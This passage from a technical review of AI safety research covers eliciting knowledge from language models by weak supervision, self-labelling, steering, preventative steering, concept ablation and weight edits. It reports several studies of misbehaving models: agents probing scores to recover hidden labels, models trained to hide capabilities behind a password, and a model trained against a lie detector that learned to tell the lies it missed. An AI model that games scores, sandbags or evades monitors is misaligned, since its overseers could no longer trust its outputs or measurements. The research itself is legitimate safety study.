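The agents didn't have the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. They were choosing methods using feedback based on the correct labels, which nobody has for real hard cases. Some worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The best method carried over to mathematics and code, so it wasn't just a product of this search. Another method failed on code, where the student's own untrained predictions were poor. When the team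 tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They attribute this to how they asked the model for its preferences, which produced answers too weak to correct the labels.

### Letting the model label its own data

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does without a supervisor's labels. Its method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores a set of labels by

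U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and has the model predict the label, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
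3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/T), where T gets smaller as the search continues. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start.
5. It repeats these steps, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled.

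The paper illustrates the score with four statements: (A) lying is more harmless than honesty, (B) honesty is more harmless than lying, (C) hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (D) the reverse of C. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 1.

| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
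|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

Calling everything true makes the labels easy to predict, so the score must also penalize contradictions. The second row is as consistent as the first but has every label reversed. Contrast-consistent search can't tell such sets apart, but the model can here because it already associates the word "harmless" with honesty more than with lying.

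Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones on three benchmarks: recognising correct solutions to mathematics problems (GSM8K), recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca). In a fourth task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. This was the task on which the human annotators described earlier agreed perfectly but were only 60% accurate.

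| Task | Supplied labels | Model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The supplied labels are correct answers, except for Alpaca, where they come from single human annotators. The blog result is the most relevant to hard cases, because the model reached about 80% on a task where people's labels would have limited it. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors worked much worse, so label accuracy doesn't fully explain the method's success. Perhaps the model's own mistakes do less harm because they at least fit its understanding of the task.

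The method also produced a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce the search with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and a developer without correct labels wouldn't have known to stop at 75%.

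They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key to identify which answers to a question had the same label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of several others. Much simpler methods, such as having the model label examples and using those labels in its next prompt, came close to the published results, which suggests these benchmarks are easy tests of elicitation. With over ten times more training examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained less or their accuracy collapsed.

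### Comparison with steering and editing

| Approach | What people must supply | Computing cost | Precision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy cases | Correct labels for easier questions | One training run | Broad change | Gains shrink as questions get harder |
| Weak supervisor | Imperfect labels for hard questions | One training run, plus the supervisor's labels | Broad change | The model copies the supervisor's errors |
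| Internal coherence maximization | Questions, a task description and a consistency rule | A long search, then a training run | Broad change | The labels fit a different concept |
| Steering | Contrast pairs, and usually scores for choosing settings | Cheap to build, costlier to tune | Adjustable strength | Side effects and uneven results |
| Fact edit | The correct answer | A short optimisation per fact | One fact at a time | Consequences don't follow |

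Internal coherence maximization needs the least human judgement but a lot of computing. To score each new label, the model must predict all the existing labels again, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. Building a steering vector usually takes only one pass over the contrast pairs, though choosing its settings can take many more.

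Developers can undo any of these changes if they keep the original weights. Steering is more flexible because they can weaken it or switch it off for a single question, whereas they can't easily remove one unwanted effect of a training run and keep the rest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their method gives people limited control over how the trained model behaves, so someone still has to describe the task or write down principles for it.

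Training has usually elicited more than steering has. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, fine-tuning revealed the capability best, giving examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering was ineffective. Honesty fine-tuning also did better than steering on the censored Qwen models. Steering might have worked better if it had been tuned better, but needing careful tuning is a disadvantage when nobody can score the results.

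### All of them depend on salience

In the experiment with poems about the sun, the wanted concept wasn't salient, and internal coherence maximization did no better than guessing. It did so even though labels based on the word "sun" would be perfectly consistent and a model could probably predict them from one another after enough examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains more generally that searching for coherent labels favours those most probable under the pretrained model, so pretraining determines which coherent labels the search selects.

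A few correct labels could reveal the preference for the sun, and so could a steering vector built from poems with and without the sun. Either way, someone would have to know about the preference first. Fact edits don't depend on salience, but they require knowing the correct answer.

Weak supervision also works better when the concept is more salient. When Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the text of the chatbot replies, without showing them which replies people preferred, the students later recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. Training on flawed, weak labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. On language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels to a pretrained model's last layer averaged 72% accuracy. A probe fitted the same way after the model had trained on weak labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning.

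This dependence is most dangerous when a mistaken human belief is more salient than the truth. The prompting and probing methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* often failed for a similar reason. Fine-tuning might do better. But Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from a very powerful model, because a widely shared mistake can be as consistent as the truth.

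## What do steering and editing add to training?

Developers can combine steering with training. While a model trains, they can add a vector to its activations, remove a direction from them, or base a reward on a probe's output. Steering and training also overlap, because some fine-tuning does little more than add a constant vector to the activations.

### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

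Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tuned models that learn things that none of their training examples state. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions between cities and an unnamed "City 12345". The model could then name the real city and answer other questions about it. In another task, they trained it to always pick the riskier of two options, without saying which was riskier. The model then described itself as a risk-taker.

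They trained a small addition to the weights (LoRA) at a single layer, so fine-tuning added only one vector per token there. They recorded these vectors for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In most tasks, nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, which means that fine-tuning added roughly the same direction, or its opposite, whatever the text was about.

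Wang and colleagues then trained a single vector without LoRA. It generalized at least as well as LoRA on the tasks about risk, cities and mathematical functions. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

An obvious vector to try for a city is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". This vector worked in early layers, but the learned vectors usually had very low cosine similarity to the obvious ones, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Training runs with different random seeds also produced dissimilar vectors, so quite different vectors can give a model much the same knowledge. A developer who looked for a change in behaviour along one known direction could therefore miss it.

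The finding comes from narrow tasks in one model, and ordinary post-training covers far more. Where it holds, fine-tuning and steering differ mainly in how they find the vector. Fine-tuning learns whichever vector fits the labels, while in steering the developer specifies the property with a contrast pair.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

If graders reward flattery as well as good answers, training on their labels would teach the model both. Preventative steering, introduced in 2025, adds a vector for flattery during training and removes it afterwards. This vector is a persona vector, a difference in means for a character trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the weights don't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

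In an invented example, a model starts with a projection of 1 along the flattery direction, and matching the flattering training answers requires a projection of 6. In this simplified case, training changes the weights until the projection reaches 6.

| Vector added during training | Projection at the start | Change that training makes | Projection after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +5 | 6 |
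| +5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| +8 | 9 | −3 | −2 |
| −3 | −2 | +8 | 9 |

When the flattery vector is added at +5 during training, the model learns no flattery. At +8, training counteracts the vector and leaves the model less flattering than it began. Subtracting the vector makes the model learn more flattery.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this pushback while training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. A judge scored the resulting model 91.7 out of 100 for "evil" without protection and 33.3 with preventative steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely lowered the score. Stronger preventative steering lowered it to 2.8, but also stopped the model from learning harmless things. To measure this side effect, they rewrote the training answers in capital letters, which the model should still have learned to use. Its output was 99.4% capitals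 without steering and 50.8% at the steering strength that gave the "evil" score of 33.3.

Preventative steering reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. This is discouraging for hard cases, because hallucination is closer than malice to the problem of wrong answers.

Grant and colleagues also found a check that a developer can run before training. They calculated whether the training data would push the model's activations towards or away from a trait once they had added the vector. This correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The check doesn't require scoring outputs. However, it also gave a favourable result for hallucination in this model, even though the protection was weak.

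A simpler alternative is inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and leaves the request out afterwards. It worked about as well against evil as steering did, with a score of 31.6. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that it removed 75% to 90% of the misalignment caused by exploiting flawed rewards in production training. But it works poorly if a prompt can't bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, including hate speech that the model refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three.

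Either way, the developer has to know which trait to add. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search for it by identifying the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones before training starts. In Dolci, a common open dataset of preferences, they found signals that made models more sycophantic and easier to jailbreak. They treat a reward as a sum of scores for different concepts, so a developer can also subtract an unwanted one directly:

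r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. They tested this by planting five traits, such as overconfidence, in 5% of the training data. Preventative steering, inoculation prompting and the corrected reward all substantially reduced the traits.

This could help with hard cases, because a person can object to rewarding a confident tone without knowing which answers are right. It wouldn't help if graders made a factual mistake that no visible concept explained.

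### Removing a direction during training

Training data often fit more than one lesson. Examples of reckless medical advice could teach a model to be reckless about medicine, or to be a reckless character who misbehaves on every subject. Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, tries to block one of these lessons by removing its directions from the activations throughout training:

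h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors for the unwanted concept. The developer removes these directions only during training, so the model has to fit the data without using them.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried the same kind of operation on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the persona directions, Nadaf gave the original model identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one as careful. Nobody has to judge which responses are correct. After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the persona directions during training reduced this rate to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

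However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can stop a model from learning one thing while still letting it learn another.

Riché and colleagues tested that separation by including a desirable trait in their training data. In one of nine setups, the training answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning to give dangerous advice. On average, concept ablation had a worse trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, although the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking.

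Misalignment may also develop through parts of the model that training didn't constrain. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged models from strengthening a small set of internal features during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

The effect of an intervention depends on when a developer makes it and whether they steer toward or away from a direction. When Nadaf removed the persona directions only while running a model that had already learned the bad advice, misalignment fell by 36%. Nadaf reports that misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. The last row of the flattery table shows how this can happen.

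### Training towards a direction

Developers can also train a desired direction into the weights. A 2024 method called representation tuning does this by adding a term to the training objective that favors activations that align with a direction such as honesty. The model then needs no steering when it runs. Ren and colleagues tried similar activation training on the MASK benchmark, and it improved honesty only modestly.

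Chen, Vyas and colleagues reported two further uses of steering vectors in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (October 2026). The first improves fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each problem, they subtracted the model's average activation on its own answer from its average activation on the reference solution. They shifted the activations slightly in the direction of this difference during training, but not afterwards. For comparison, they added the average difference to ordinarily trained models at run time.

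| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Vector during training | Vector added only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 59.1% | 64.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.9% | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 80.1% | 84.6% | 77.0% |

The same kind of vector helped during training but did harm afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that it supplies the style and format of the reference solutions, so the weights can learn the rest, including more of the mathematics. They found that training changed the activations in a direction almost at right angles to the vector, which supports this explanation, but they haven't yet tested it by experiment. On coding problems, the vector hardly helped, and in two models it pointed partly away from the direction associated with passing the tests.

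The second use is in reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times, and each attempt gets an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its hardest problems. Chen and colleagues therefore rank the wrong attempts by how far their activations lie along a direction that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, and add a small multiple of this score to the advantage.

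The gains were small. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1%, which is within the variation between runs. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose more, from 81.8% to 84.5%.

Both uses depend on correct labels, either reference solutions or a program that checks answers. A developer might instead find the correctness direction on easy problems and use it to rank attempts at unsolved ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and a direction found on easy problems may not track correctness on harder ones.

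### An honest copy as an overseer

A developer can also use a steered model in training without deploying it. For example, if a model conceals a gap in a proof, the developer could steer a copy towards honesty and ask it to review the proof. Steering might make the copy worse at other tasks, such as writing emails, but that wouldn't matter as long as it could still recognise the gap. The copy has the same weights, so it should know most of what the original knows, unlike a weaker human or AI reviewer.

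The AuditBench experiments tested part of this idea. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector helped an investigator find hidden behaviours, but the steered models were answering questions about themselves. A direct test would have a steered copy and an unsteered copy judge the original model's work on problems whose answers the developers had hidden, then compare the accuracy of their verdicts.

A copy could fail at this in three ways. It shares the original model's sincere mistakes, so it can report only errors that the model can recognise. Steering may also impair the ability it needs, as target steering did on exam questions. Finally, an honest copy may still have poor judgement, since the misaligned model that Herbster and colleagues steered towards honesty still gave many misaligned answers.

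False alarms could be a problem too. In a set of 1,000 proofs, 100 might contain a gap that the original noticed and hid. A copy that reports 80% of these gaps and wrongly reports a gap in 10% of the other proofs would flag 170 proofs, of which only 80 (47%) would have a concealed gap. The flags may still be useful, since a mathematician can check one named step more easily than a whole proof.

### Rewarding an internal measure

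The developer might then want to use the copy's verdicts, or a probe's readings, as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. They had a stronger model with web search label factual claims as supported or not, and trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

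The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before correction. The rest depended on continued monitoring and correction, including choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring with the stronger model, so a limited number of expensive labels could support far more training.

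The main objection is that a measure can stop working once training rewards it. A model can score better on an honesty probe by becoming more honest or by producing dishonest answers that the probe misses. Labels would reveal the difference on easy cases, but on hard cases, where correct labels are missing, the developer may see only the improved score.

Grant and colleagues did not use the activation reading as a reward, but it still diverged widely from the model's behaviour. After preventative steering, the model's activations lay further from the "evil" direction than the original model's, but its answers still scored 33.3 for evil. Training had pushed directly against that direction, so a good reading was no longer strong evidence of good behaviour.

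In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this kind of training fails. They created 65,000 examples, each containing a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an executive asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples, then simulated graders who preferred lies unless the detector caught them. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

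If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie is worth

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

on average. This is more than 1 only when *t* is below a third. A model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch should therefore learn to tell the truth if the detector catches most of them. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, it lied in over 85% of its answers if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. It had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of its answers were lies.

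The result also depended on the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Training maximised

J = R − βD

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At very low values, the lies all followed the same odd template, which began by announcing a cautious response. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

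Direct preference optimization was safer. With realistic lie detectors, the trained model lied in under 25% of its answers. The model learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can't try out many lies and see which ones get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave used only one dataset, and they are unsure whether their results extend to much more capable models.

### Keeping some measures out of training

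A developer can respond by using one measure for training and reserving another for testing, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Steering can provide the second measure. For example, the developer could train the model with a reward from a probe, then question a copy steered toward honesty, whose answers were never used in training.

The two measures need to have different weaknesses, because two detectors trained on the same kinds of lie might miss the same new kinds. The developer also can't use the reserved measure to choose between many trained models, since that would also select for models with good readings.

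It also helps if the model can't influence how a measure works. Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations as it read the trained model's answers, and Prasad and colleagues did the same with their reward probes during training. A model in training could evade these measures by changing its wording but not by changing its own activations. The evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiments was also incomplete, because many of the lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

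### What is left for weight edits?

Weight edits have the narrowest use. If a developer finds that a model relies on an outdated constant or can recite a private document, a small edit can deal with the fault much sooner than the next training run. The developer knows exactly what is wrong and can test whether the edit has fixed it. Edits help little with hard cases because finding the fault is most of the problem. Making many edits requires care even when the faults are known, because damage from successive edits builds up.

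Broad dispositions seem harder to edit out than single facts. Nadaf tried three edits to remove misalignment after training, and none worked. One subtracted the persona component from the weight change produced by fine-tuning, but that component was only 0.3% of the total change, so removing it made little difference. All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, and another method might work better. Still, the failures show that a developer can find a direction in the activations without knowing which weights to change.

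Nadaf also used steering to test whether an edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it. If an edit removes a disposition, bringing the behaviour back should require stronger steering. The edited model became misaligned at the same steering strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what they represented still lay in the part of activation space that the edit was meant to clear.

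A developer could use this test on other edits without knowing the answers to hard questions, as long as the unwanted behaviour is recognisable when it returns. The test would work for a model that had learned to flatter or to sabotage code openly. But if a model makes subtle errors in research, the developer would again need someone who could spot them.
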